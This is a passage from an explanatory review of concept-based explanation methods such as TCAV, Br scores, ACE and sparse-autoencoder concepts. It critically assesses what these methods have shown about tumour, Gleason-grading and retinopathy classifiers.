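Even a random direction produces a TCAV score and a Br score, so the analyst needs to know what scores to expect by chance. For every random vector v, the opposite vector −v is equally likely. Reversing the vector reverses the sign of every sensitivity, so a TCAV score of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and a positive mean becomes negative. Over many random vectors, the TCAV score therefore averages 0.5 and the mean sensitivity averages 0. However, a single random vector can easily score 0.9, so one high TCAV score is weak evidence that the concept influences the diagnosis.

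Graziani and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation 30 times for each concept and compared the average with these values, 0.5 for TCAV and 0 for Br. They used a two-tailed t-test, which looks for a difference in either direction. For TCAV the test statistic is

t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √30)

where s is the standard deviation of the 30 scores. If the scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, t is about 5.5, far more than chance would normally produce. If they average 0.52, t is about 1.1 and the result could easily be luck.

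Testing several concepts gives luck several opportunities. With a significance level of 0.01 and six independent tests of irrelevant concepts, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 6%. The Bonferroni correction, which Graziani and colleagues applied, compensates by dividing the level by the number of tests. For six concepts, a p-value then has to be below about 0.0017 instead of 0.01. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from the chance value if the concept were irrelevant.)

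The test was useful for the two nuclear measures with poor regressions. The Euler number had a p-value of 0.01 with TCAV but 1.0 with Br, and eccentricity had 0.02 with TCAV but 0.30 with Br. The other four measures had p-values of 0.002 or less with both scores. Multiplying by R² moves the Br scores of poorly fitted vectors towards zero, so they no longer differ significantly from chance. This is the best argument for Br over TCAV, although an analyst who checked R² first would have excluded the Euler number and eccentricity anyway.

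Graziani and colleagues do not state whether the reported p-values already include the correction. If they don't, the TCAV result for texture correlation, at 0.002, narrowly misses the corrected threshold. A more basic problem is that all 30 repetitions draw on the same 300 patches with outlined nuclei, so they aren't independent experiments. A small p-value shows that the procedure gives a stable result with these patches, but a different set of patients might give a different result. It also doesn't show that an effect is large, because a TCAV score that averaged 0.52 with very little variation would easily pass the test.

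### Zeros and ones

Graziani and colleagues also tried the scores on their network for handwritten zeros and ones, using each digit's area, the length of its outline (perimeter) and its eccentricity. Ones are long and thin, so eccentricity should push the output towards "one". Zeros have more ink and a longer outline, so area and perimeter should push it towards "zero". These were the results, with positive Br scores pointing towards "one":

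| | Area | Eccentricity | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Br | −1.0 | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| TCAV | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

All three Br scores have the expected sign. They also agree with a simpler check that needs no concept vectors, which is to correlate the measure directly with the network's output. This correlation was 0.84 for eccentricity and −0.96 for perimeter.

Graziani and colleagues conclude that TCAV identifies only eccentricity as relevant, which is hard to accept. The chance value for TCAV is 0.5, so a score of 0 is as far from chance as a score of 1. A score of 0 for area means that a larger area would raise the "one" output in none of the images, as expected if area pushes the output towards "zero". Such a result would be significant under their own two-tailed test from 2018. TCAV and Br agree here on all three concepts.

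The TCAV score is the fraction of sensitivities that are positive, so a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one. A concept that always lowers the output and a concept that never affects it both score 0. A reader told that TCAV measures "positive influence" may also take 0 to mean "no influence". The sign of Br shows the direction of influence, which is a real advantage for clinicians, though only in how the result is presented.

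The design of the network also limits what this test can show about either score. It has a single hidden layer between the pixels and the output, and the output is the logistic function of a weighted sum of that layer's activations. If w is the list of weights and the concept vectors come from that layer, the sensitivity works out as

S(x) = f(x) · (1 − f(x)) · (w · v)

The first two factors are positive for every image, and the last, w · v, is the same for every image. So unless w · v is zero, all the sensitivities to a concept have the same sign, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Even a random direction would get one of these scores.

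Br has a similar problem. The variation between images comes only from f(x) · (1 − f(x)), which doesn't depend on the concept, so μ / σ is the same for all three concepts except for its sign. The size of Br can therefore differ between concepts only through R². The results roughly fit this. Eccentricity and perimeter have the same R² and the same size of Br, and the ratio of their R² to that of area is 0.96, not far from the 0.92 in the table. The experiment is a fair check that the signs are right, but it can't show whether Br ranks concepts by their influence.

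The score also cannot separate one concept from another. The vectors for eccentricity and perimeter were 174 degrees apart, almost exactly opposite. Among zeros and ones, more elongated digits also have shorter outlines, so increasing eccentricity and shortening the outline move the activations in nearly the same direction. The network might use either feature, or a different one that correlates with both. Clinical features are often related in the same way. Whether a derivative can show a cause at all is a separate question.

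### More than two classes

A retinopathy classifier has three outputs: normal, pre-plus and plus. For a network like this, Graziani and colleagues calculate a separate sensitivity for each output:

S_m(x) = v · ∂z_m / ∂Φ(x)

Here z_m is the raw score for class m, before softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The Br scores for every combination of output and true class form a matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each true class. With three classes, each concept has nine scores, so six concepts have 54.

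The scores on the diagonal show how a concept affects the correct output. For example, a positive score for tortuosity in the plus column and plus row means that more tortuous vessels would raise the plus score of eyes with plus disease. The scores off the diagonal show how the concept affects incorrect outputs. A positive score in the pre-plus column and plus row would mean that more tortuosity raises the plus score of eyes with only pre-plus disease, which might help explain why the network mistakes them for plus.

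Graziani and colleagues demonstrated the matrix on all ten digits, using a network with a second hidden layer. The vector for eccentricity had an R² of 0.86. In their example, stretching a three vertically makes the network more likely to mistake it for a nine, a seven or a five. They calculated these scores on only 30 test images. If the images cover the digits evenly, each column is based on three images, which is very few for estimating the standard deviation in the score's denominator.

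A diagnosis can also become less likely when its raw score rises, because probabilities depend on the differences between raw scores. If more tortuosity raises the plus score by 0.2 and the pre-plus score by 0.5, plus becomes less likely relative to pre-plus, even though its sensitivity to tortuosity is positive. The analyst therefore has to compare the average sensitivities of all the outputs for the same eyes. The Br matrix alone doesn't allow this comparison, because each cell has its own divisor.

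Each raw score is usually a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer before the output, so its gradient there is the same for every image. The standard deviation is then zero and the matrix can't be calculated, so the analyst has to use an earlier layer.

### Comparing layers

Sensitivities are hard to compare between layers because layers differ so much in size. The first layer of the tumour classifier has about 800,000 activations without pooling and 64 with it. A random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√64 = 0.125 along any given direction in the smaller space and about 0.001 in the larger one. A sensitivity that would be unremarkable among 64 activations could therefore be exceptional among 800,000. Br does not solve this because it is scaled separately within each layer, so a concept can score 1 in both an early and a late layer while having much more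 influence in one of them.

Hugo Yeche, Justin Harrison and Tess Berthier proposed an alternative in 2019, which the review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) calls Uniform unit Ball surface Sampling (UBS). The name suggests that the method compares the concept vector with random vectors of the same length, drawn evenly from the surface of a ball of radius 1. Such a comparison would put layers of different sizes on a common scale. They applied the method to mammograms, and their concepts were radiomic features, which are measurements of shape, texture and intensity that software computes from radiology images. According to *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), they used patches of mammograms to find which of these features mattered for classifying calcifications and masses.

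That review describes UBS as independent of both the layer and how the layer represents the concept. If the second property means that the score leaves out R², a badly fitted vector would not lower the score, and the analyst would have to check the regression separately. Graziani and colleagues also mention simpler alternatives, such as the largest sensitivity in a class or the ratio of positive to negative sensitivities. In the earlier example, the largest sensitivity would be that of the third patch, the only one in which nuclear area had much effect.

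## What have concept explanations shown about tumour classifiers?

Graziani and colleagues developed regression concept vectors on the ResNet101 tumour patch classifier whose R² values appear above. They published its concept scores in 2018 and a second set in 2020. Both sets suggest that the classifier responds more consistently to the texture of nuclei than to their size. Later studies used software to find the concepts, and the most recent ones explain classifiers built on much larger networks.

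### The breast tissue study

Graziani and colleagues started with the ResNet101 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They trained it further on more than 40,000 patches cut from random positions in the annotated Camelyon slides at the highest magnification. They standardised the staining and varied the colours at random to make the network less sensitive to differences between hospitals. Over five random splits, it classified 92.4% of patches from unseen patients correctly. A stronger classifier of Camelyon patches reached 98.7%, and it may well use different features.

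In 2020 Graziani and colleagues described this training as fine-tuning the network's decision layer. If only that layer changed, the earlier layers kept their ImageNet weights, and the R² values measure how much a network trained on photographs can detect in tissue. The classifier would have learned only how to weigh the features from those earlier layers. The 2018 paper doesn't mention limiting training to the decision layer, so the 2020 description may just be loosely worded.

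Graziani and colleagues fitted the concept vectors on the 300 breast patches with outlined nuclei but measured the sensitivities on 300 lymph node patches from Camelyon. This assumes that "larger nuclei" is the same direction in both tissues, which they couldn't check because they had no outlined nuclei from Camelyon.

These are the scores from 2020, with the p-values from 2018:

| Concept measure | TCAV | Br | p-value, TCAV | p-value, Br |
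|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear area | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Texture contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| ASM | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Texture correlation | 0.01 | −1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Eccentricity | excluded | excluded | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Euler number | excluded | excluded | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The 2018 scores were similar where the paper states them: 0.75 and 0.25 for texture contrast, and 0.1 and −1 for texture correlation.

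### Texture and size

More texture contrast would raise the tumour score in 72% of the patches, while a higher ASM (more uniform nuclei) would raise it in only 5% and a higher texture correlation in 1%. So all three texture measures indicate that the classifier tends to give higher tumour scores when the grey levels inside the nuclei vary sharply from pixel to pixel than when the nuclei are smooth.

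However, these are not three independent findings. The definitions of texture contrast and texture correlation imply that, for any one nucleus,

texture contrast = 2σ² × (1 − texture correlation)

where σ² is the variance of the grey levels. If σ² stays the same, texture contrast can only rise when texture correlation falls. Opposite signs for the two measures are therefore close to what the arithmetic would produce anyway.

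A simpler check supports the result for texture contrast. In 2018 Graziani and colleagues also correlated each measure directly with the classifier's output on the 300 breast patches, and texture contrast had the largest coefficient, 0.41. Squaring it gives 0.17, so texture contrast accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the output. Features that nobody measured could account for much of the rest.

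The result for nuclear area is harder to interpret because the two scores seem to conflict. The TCAV score of 0.34 means that larger nuclei would raise the tumour score in only about a third of the patches, while the positive Br means that they would still raise it on average. This can happen if a minority of patches respond strongly, as in the three-patch example above. So it would be wrong to tell a pathologist either that this classifier associates large nuclei with tumour or that it associates them with healthy tissue.

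This is odd for lymph nodes, where nuclear size should be one of the easier cues because carcinoma cells usually have much larger nuclei than lymphocytes. Perhaps the network can classify the images without it, or perhaps the vector from breast tissue doesn't represent nuclear size well in a lymph node.

The Br of texture correlation is ten times that of area, but that isn't enough to conclude that texture matters more than size. Br reflects the consistency of an effect more than its size, and a poorly fitted vector also lowers it. Without pooling, all four measures had similar R² values, so the gap would have to come from the sensitivities. With maximum pooling, the R² for area fell to zero in one early layer, and we could learn little about the network from a low Br there. The table of scores doesn't name the layer or the pooling. The 2018 study used no pooling and got nearly the same scores,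 which makes it more likely that the gap comes from the sensitivities.

### Do the results agree with the grading guidelines?

Graziani and colleagues conclude that the explanations are in line with clinicians' guidelines. For breast cancer that means the Nottingham system, and they tested only part of it:

| Nottingham criterion | Concept measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tubule formation | None | Not tested |
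| Nuclear pleomorphism: size | Area | Direction unclear |
| Nuclear pleomorphism: shape | Eccentricity, Euler number | Regression failed |
| Nuclear pleomorphism: texture | Texture contrast, ASM, texture correlation | Expected direction |
| Dividing cells | None | Not tested |

The agreement therefore depends on texture. Even for pleomorphism the match is loose, because the word refers to differences between nuclei, which their average area doesn't show. The standard deviation of the areas would be a better measure.

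In 2018 Graziani and colleagues linked the texture result to hyperchromatism, the abnormally dark staining of nuclei that pathologists treat as a warning sign. But an evenly dark nucleus has no texture contrast and the highest possible ASM, so on these results, making a nucleus more evenly dark would push the classifier towards "non-tumour". Coarse, clumped chromatin (the material that takes up the stain) fits the scores better. An analyst could test for hyperchromatism by using the average darkness of the nuclei as a concept measure.

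The failure of the two shape measures is not evidence that the classifier ignores shape. A hand-drawn nucleus is nearly always a single piece without holes, so its Euler number is 1. The average therefore hardly varies between patches, which leaves the regression almost nothing to predict. Eccentricity misses irregular outlines, because a nucleus can be round overall and still ragged at the edge. The 2020 paper concludes that these two concepts were not appropriate to the task. That seems fair, but it means nobody has tested the shape criterion.

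A high TCAV score for ASM would have been a clear disagreement with pathologists, because it would mean that smoother nuclei raise the tumour score. The score was not high, which is evidence in favour of the classifier. It would also have been a disagreement if a concept from outside the guidelines, such as the amount of stain, had a larger effect than any of the nuclear measures. The test could not have shown this, because all six concepts came from the guidelines. The TCAV score of 0.34 for area looks like mild disagreement, since pathologists assign higher grades to larger nuclei.

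The study shows that three related texture measures shift this classifier's output in a medically sensible direction. This result is useful, but much more limited than showing that the classifier follows the Nottingham system.

### Letting the software find the concepts

Automated concept-based explanation (ACE), a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, extracts candidate concepts from the images, so nobody has to choose them in advance. *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) tested ACE on skin cancer classifiers.

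ACE first cuts each image into segments of similar colour. Sauter and colleagues did this three times per image, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch both small and large structures. The software then runs every segment through the network and groups segments with similar activations. From each group it keeps the segments closest to the centre, up to 40, and treats them as examples of one concept. Finally, it fits a CAV to these examples and calculates a TCAV score. Sauter and colleagues repeated this last step 100 times and used a t-test to discard concepts that scored no differently from random segments. ACE outputs unnamed groups of segments with scores, so a person has to look at each group and decide what it shows.

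To find out whether ACE reveals faults, they planted some. They trained networks on deliberately flawed data, following an earlier study of heatmaps by Hägele and colleagues, and compared ACE with Guided Grad-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM that adds fine detail:

| Planted fault | ACE | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| A red square in the corner of every tumour patch | A group of segments that all contain the square | Highlights the square, but also scattered cells |
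| Melanoma and other skin cancers from two collections with different scanners and stains | One significant concept, with all its segments from one collection | Highlights the lower edge of the patch |
| Tumour patches half as likely to appear in training | Four of five concepts point to "non-cancerous" | Highlights no specific structure |
| No slides with reticular dermis (the deeper layer of the skin) in training | Five of six concepts point to "non-cancerous" | Highlights more non-cancerous tissue |

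Sauter and colleagues conclude that ACE is a valid way to find faults like these and works best alongside heatmaps, but the details are less encouraging.

The red square should be the easiest case, since the network classified every test patch correctly and the square marked every tumour patch. ACE found the square, but the appendix shows that the group of red squares was the only concept without a significant score. Its average TCAV score was 0.44 for cancerous tissue, with a standard deviation of 0.50, so most of the 100 runs must have given a score near 0 or near 1, with the direction of the effect flipping from run to run. The procedure discards concepts that fail the t-test, so an analyst who followed it would have discarded the red square, even though it was the correct answer.

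In the test with two collections, all the melanoma patches came from one collection and all the other patches came from the second. Any concept specific to melanoma would therefore consist of segments from a single collection, even if the network had learned real signs of melanoma. The better evidence is that the segments shared a range of colours but no particular cell shape or texture, though Sauter and colleagues admit that this is hard to see.

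For the other two faults, the main clue is the shift from cancerous to non-cancerous concepts compared with a network trained on better data. A hospital would rarely have that second network. The charts for the two faults also look alike, so a reader can't tell from them which fault is present. The third experiment was also small. It used 60 slides and reserved a sixth for testing, and the published accuracy figures fit a test set of only ten patches.

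Sauter and colleagues did not test a fault that depends on position, because ACE shows segments without their surroundings. A heatmap could show that a network used only the centre of each patch, but ACE could not. However, ACE gave the clearer explanation of a network that had no planted fault and separated melanoma from other skin cancers. Guided Grad-CAM highlighted nuclei. The two significant ACE concepts contained similar-looking cells in different surroundings, which suggests that the network relied partly on the tissue around the cells.

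ACE fills the area around each image segment with grey before running it through the network, and the networks responded to the shape of the cut-out as if it were a sign of cancer. Sauter and colleagues solved this by adding random grey rectangles to the training images, but this fix has to be made before training, so it doesn't help when ACE is applied to a network that is already trained. They also had to choose the number of groups by trial and error, because too many produced duplicates and too few mixed different structures together.

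### Foundation models

Many newer classifiers build on a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of tissue images, usually not labelled with diagnoses. The foundation model turns each image patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a smaller classifier uses these to make the diagnosis. Innani and colleagues warn that the size of foundation models doesn't make them easier to interpret. They surveyed more than 100 explanation studies in pathology and found only a few that tested three things together: whether a feature affects the output, whether a concept matches its clinical meaning, and whether the explanation holds at other hospitals.

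An embedding is a set of activations, so an analyst could fit a CAV or RCV to it. Recent studies often split it into many candidate concepts at once, using a sparse autoencoder. *SCALE* (2026) gives a typical design for an embedding x of 1,536 numbers:

z = max(0, W₁ · x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂ · z + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ z

The first line computes 12,288 features from the embedding, and the second approximately reconstructs the embedding from those features. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to reduce the loss. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large feature values, so most features are zero for any given patch. Ideally, each nonzero feature represents one recognisable pattern. As with ACE, the features have no names, so a pathologist has to look at examples to name them.

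Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, avoid this step by starting with words. They collected 989 terms for visible tissue features from the captions of educational pathology videos. A vision-language model places these terms in the same space as the image embeddings, so every term has a direction. The classifier they explain combines the embeddings of a slide's patches into one weighted average and applies a linear formula to it. Their method, SCOPE, approximates that average with a small number of terms:

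slide embedding = Σ w_k · c_k + remainder

log-odds of the diagnosis = Σ w_k · (β · c_k) + β · remainder + constant

Here c_k is the direction of term k, w_k is the amount of it in the slide (never negative), and β is the classifier's list of weights. If "clear cytoplasm" has a w_k of 0.3 and β · c_k is 2, the term adds 0.6 to the log-odds. β · c_k has the same role as conceptual sensitivity, but SCOPE multiplies it by w_k, so a term with a w_k of zero contributes nothing.

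Lazard and colleagues tested the explanations on seven tasks in six organs, with 11 classes whose appearance pathologists already know. A language model turned each class's list of terms into a short description, and a second step compared it with a reference that pathologists had checked. The F1 score combines the share of the description that is correct with the share of the reference that it covers, and 1 is perfect:

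| Way of choosing terms | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| Similarity to all 989 terms | 0.11 |
| The 25 most similar terms for each patch | 0.31 |
| Sparse combination for each patch | 0.47 |
| Sparse combination for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

Scoring every term by its similarity to the image was no better than chance, because many related terms score highly at once. A sparse combination selects only a few of them. SCOPE took 5.5 milliseconds for an average slide, compared with an estimated 66.5 seconds for the patch-by-patch version. Results varied by disease, from 0.69 for clear-cell kidney cancer to 0.38 for cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts.

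A language model made the comparisons, but its scores correlated closely (0.87) with a pathologist's on a subset. The larger limitation is that explanations score well on the benchmark when they match the textbook, so a faithful explanation of a classifier that relied on a staining artefact would get a low score. SCOPE's F1 of 0.50 shows that it can recover medical knowledge from a classifier. This is good evidence that its terms are meaningful, but weaker evidence that they account for the classifier's decisions, particularly since the remainder also contributes to the log-odds.

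In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) test the decisions directly by removing concepts. They used the foundation model UNI2-h to produce embeddings of 4,048 prostate biopsy slides and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. They then adjusted the autoencoder on 812 tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands, which have sieve-like holes. This linked 69 of the autoencoder's 2,048 features to six named structures. A separate network uses all 2,048 features to assign the Gleason patterns, numbered 3 to 5, on which the grade of a prostate cancer depends. Because that network was trained on the sparse features, the explanation is only partly post hoc.

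Zafeiriou and colleagues measured a structure's influence by setting its features to zero and rerunning the grading network. Removing the named features of a Gleason pattern eliminated between 49% and 98% of the network's predictions of that pattern. Removing unnamed features might also disrupt the network, so they repeated the test with 20 random sets of the same size and activity for each named set. Every named set had a larger effect than any of its random counterparts.

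The names also fit other data. Without retraining, the features for cribriform glands detected them in biopsies from another hospital with an AUC of 0.85. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) With the removal test, these results cover all three checks that Innani and colleagues rarely found together.

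At the lower end of the range, the network still made about half of its predictions of a pattern without that pattern's named features, so it must have found enough evidence in the unnamed ones. The named structures also overlap. Comedonecrosis (dead tissue in the middle of a tumour gland) shares most of its features with cords (thin rows of tumour cells) because the pathologists often marked both in the same places. Removing the features of one therefore removes many of the other's, so the test can't show which of the two the network depends on.

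## What have concept explanations shown about retinopathy classifiers?

Ophthalmologists already grade retinal images by a short list of visible signs, so these images are well suited to concept methods. Studies of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, have used concept activation vectors (CAVs) for its lesions. Studies of retinopathy of prematurity (ROP) have used regression for the width and twisting of the blood vessels.

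### Lesions as concepts

Diabetic retinopathy has five levels, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative, when fragile new vessels grow). Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, use six lesions as concepts:

| Lesion | Appearance | Place in the grading criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | Tiny bulges in small vessels | The only lesion at level 1 |
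| Haemorrhages | Spots of blood in the retina | Level 2 and above |
| Hard exudates | Yellow deposits from leaking vessels | Level 2 and above |
| Soft exudates | Pale, fluffy patches | Level 2 and above |
| Intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) | Irregular small vessels within the retina | Mainly level 3 |
| Neovascularisation | New vessels | Level 4 only |

Kim and colleagues ran an earlier test with a similar list, on a network that assigns one of the five levels. For level 4, the TCAV score was high for the concepts that doctors associate with that level and low for one that they don't. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023), the concepts in this test included new vessels with fibrous tissue, bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel of the eye, and scars from laser treatment. The low-scoring concept was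 venous beading, in which veins look like strings of beads. Venous beading is a recognised sign of level 3, so its low score suggests that the network separates levels 3 and 4 rather than that it ignores irrelevant features.

A high TCAV score for laser scars is consistent with textbook descriptions of advanced retinopathy, but it is also a reason to test the classifier on level 4 eyes without scars. Doctors use the laser to treat advanced retinopathy, so eyes with scars have already been diagnosed. A classifier that depended on the scars would do well on treated eyes and could miss the untreated patients whom screening is supposed to find.

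At level 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as expected, but so did a concept labelled HMA. The label normally stands for haemorrhages and microaneurysms, and the concept is more common at level 2. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

However, the HMA score doesn't explain this error. A TCAV score for level 1 measures whether more of a concept would raise the level 1 output. If HMA raises that output, we would expect the network to grade level 2 eyes as level 1, which is the reverse of what happened. HMA could still be responsible if it raises the level 2 output even more. To check, an analyst would need the effect of HMA on the level 2 output for level 1 eyes, which is an off-diagonal cell in the matrix that Graziani and colleagues later proposed. The score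 does show that the network and the doctors separate the two levels differently, and developers can investigate that difference.

Another way to study neighbouring levels is to change the picture. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* describes using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw a retina as it might look at another level. Changes from a healthy eye towards "mild" included tiny dots like microaneurysms or exudates, and changes towards "moderate" included larger and more numerous lesions. A clinician can see these differences but has to name them herself, and the pictures don't measure how much each lesion contributes.

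### Two concept methods compared

Storås and Sundgaard compared TCAV with a concept bottleneck model, which derives the level from predicted lesions. For TCAV, they trained an ordinary grading network on more than 33,800 images from four collections. Each CAV came from 45 images with a lesion and 45 without it, and the researchers balanced the other lesions between the two sets. They repeated this with 20 different sets of lesion-free images and calculated TCAV scores on 50 test images from each level:

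| Level | Concepts with the highest TCAV scores | Match with the grading criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microaneurysms | Yes |
| 2 | IRMA, soft exudates, microaneurysms | Partly, since IRMA mainly indicates level 3 |
| 3 | Microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard and soft exudates, IRMA | Yes |
| 4 | Neovascularisation, then hard exudates and haemorrhages | Yes |

IRMA is also a concept from a neighbouring level, but its score is consistent with the network's mistakes. If IRMA raises the level 2 output, the network should sometimes grade level 3 eyes as level 2, and it did. Storås and Sundgaard rechecked the data and found IRMA in several level 2 images, so the network had probably learned the association from its training images.

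The match at level 4 is weaker evidence than it looks. New vessels occur only at level 4, so all 45 images with new vessels should show level 4 eyes, while most of the comparison images probably came from lower levels. The resulting vector may partly represent "level 4" instead of new vessels, and moving towards level 4 raises the level 4 output. The source collection has 287 level 4 eyes but only 49 images with outlined new vessels, so the network must be able to recognise many level 4 eyes by other signs, whatever the TCAV score for new vessels.

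Storås and Sundgaard also counted any concept with a p-value below 0.05 as significant. They ran 24 tests (six concepts at four levels), so about one should pass by chance. The random choice of example images adds more noise. *Translating theory into practice*, a study of privacy risks that includes a diabetic retinopathy classifier, reduces this noise by fitting 100 CAVs to different random subsets and averaging their directions.

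The bottleneck model needed training images with both a level and all six lesions labelled, and only one collection of 1,842 images had them. A second version used four lesions, leaving out IRMA and neovascularisation, and could learn from more collections. Accuracy depended heavily on the test images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies at the five levels, so it gives rare levels the same weight as common ones:

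| Model | Accuracy, all collections | Balanced accuracy, all collections | Accuracy, fully labelled collection | Balanced accuracy, fully labelled collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, explained with TCAV | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck, four lesions | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Bottleneck, six lesions | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |

About 68% of the images in the four collections are level 0, so a model that always answered "no disease" would be right that often. The four-lesion bottleneck is only slightly more accurate. Storås and Sundgaard conclude that TCAV currently offers the better trade-off between performance and explanation. That is reasonable for anyone choosing a method today, but the six-lesion model had less than a twentieth as many training images, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method would do better with equal data.

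A concept bottleneck model lets a clinician correct its lesion predictions and see the new diagnosis. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected every wrong lesion prediction in the test set, balanced accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.0%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%. Correcting lesions only in the images where the model had predicted the wrong retinopathy level raised balanced accuracy to 69.4%, but a clinician wouldn't know in advance which images those were.

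Even with its lesion errors corrected, the model graded only 54% of the eyes correctly. One likely reason is that the retinopathy level depends on the number of lesions as well as their types, and the six yes-or-no answers don't include the number. A concept measure could add that information.

### Choosing the vessel measures

The ROP study used concept measures from the start, and ophthalmologists helped choose them. *Deep Learning Interpretability* describes how the researchers asked ophthalmologists to sort retinal images by severity and discussed the differences with them. To explain what they were looking at, the ophthalmologists sketched how the vessels become more tortuous as the disease gets worse.

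The researchers then used measurements from older diagnostic software for ROP. They computed 11 types of vessel feature and summarised each with 13 statistics, such as its mean, median and maximum over the image, giving 143 numbers per image.

To shorten the list, the researchers trained 100 random forests on different random splits of the images. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the diagnosis, each dividing the images by one feature at a time. Each forest ranked the features by how well they separated the diagnoses, and the median tortuosity index was among the top five in all 100. The researchers discarded features that appeared in fewer than 10% of the rankings, sorted the training images by each of the best ten, and showed examples to the ophthalmologists. The ophthalmologists thought mean and median curvature seemed informative, but they weren't sure how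 mean vessel diameter was useful.

The final list had six measures, including that diameter:

| Measure | How it works | Statistics kept |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | How quickly the vessel changes direction along its length | Mean and median |
| Cumulative tortuosity index | Length along the vessel divided by the straight-line distance between its ends | Mean and median |
| Average segment diameter | Number of pixels in a vessel segment divided by its length | Median |
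| Average point diameter | Width at each point, at right angles to the vessel | Mean |

A vessel 12 mm long that connects two points 10 mm apart has a tortuosity index of 12/10 = 1.2, and a straight vessel has an index of 1. A segment 600 pixels in area and 100 pixels long has an average diameter of 6 pixels.

Curvature distinguishes a tight kink from a wide arc, but the tortuosity index doesn't. Any vessel that forms a half circle has a tortuosity index of about 1.57, whatever its size. Its curvature is 1 divided by the radius, so a half circle with a radius of 1 mm has five times the curvature of one with a radius of 5 mm.

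Choosing concepts this way is more careful than taking them straight from a guideline, because the ophthalmologists could see what each number captured. It also makes a positive result more likely, because the forests selected measures that separate normal, pre-plus and plus eyes, the same three classes the network learned to separate. Any accurate network's outputs would probably correlate with these measures, whether or not it computed anything like them.

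### Vessel shape in the activations

The ROP system has two networks. The first, a U-Net, converts the photograph into a black-and-white mask of the vessels. The second, an Inception-V1 pretrained on ImageNet, classifies the mask as normal, pre-plus or plus. The mask removes differences in pigmentation and lighting that might affect the result.

In cross-validation, the AUC was 0.94 for separating normal eyes and 0.98 for separating eyes with plus disease from the rest. On 100 test images, the best model had an accuracy of 91%, a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 94%. The test set had only 15 eyes with plus disease, so a sensitivity of 93% would mean the model found 14 of them. Missing one more would have lowered the sensitivity to 87%.

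These are the R² values at five layers, from the earliest to the deepest, with average pooling:

| Measure | conv1 | Mixed3b | Mixed4b | Mixed4c | Mixed5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tortuosity index | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mean tortuosity index | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Median curvature | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Mean curvature | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
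| Median segment diameter | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Mean point diameter | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The values are higher than for nuclei but hardly change with network depth. The first layer of such a network mostly detects edges, which may be almost enough to measure vessel shape in a vessel mask. For example, dividing the mask's white area by the total edge length gives a rough measure of vessel width. The information about vessel shape could therefore come largely from the mask, and an untrained network might do almost as well.

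The R² values are also hard to interpret because the two reports of the study give the same values but describe different test sets. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani and colleagues describe a test set of 985 images (817 normal, 148 pre-plus and 20 plus). The later chapter describes one of 100 images (54 normal, 31 pre-plus and 15 plus).

The difference matters because a vector might predict a measure only because it encodes the diagnosis. Suppose plus eyes have a median tortuosity three standard deviations above that of normal eyes, and a regression uses only the diagnosis to predict tortuosity. Its R² would be about 0.60 on the 54 normal and 15 plus images, but only about 0.17 on the 817 normal and 20 plus images. An R² of 0.72 on the larger set would therefore be good evidence that the vector carries information about tortuosity beyond the diagnosis, but the same value on the smaller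 set would be much weaker evidence.

The training numbers have a similar problem. Both reports state that the network trained on 3,024 images, but the counts for the three classes (1,084 normal, 1,074 pre-plus and 1,080 plus) add up to 3,238. The number of plus images is also surprisingly high. Both reports attribute the shortage of plus eyes in the test set to a prevalence of only 3%, which would give about 144 plus images in the full collection of 4,800. The rest may be rotated and mirrored copies, which the researchers used in training. Rotating or mirroring an image doesn't change the width or tortuosity of the vessels, so copies would add almost nothing to the regression. If the extra images are copies, the concept vectors depend on far fewer distinct eyes than the 2,164 normal and plus images suggest.

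### Scores for normal and plus eyes

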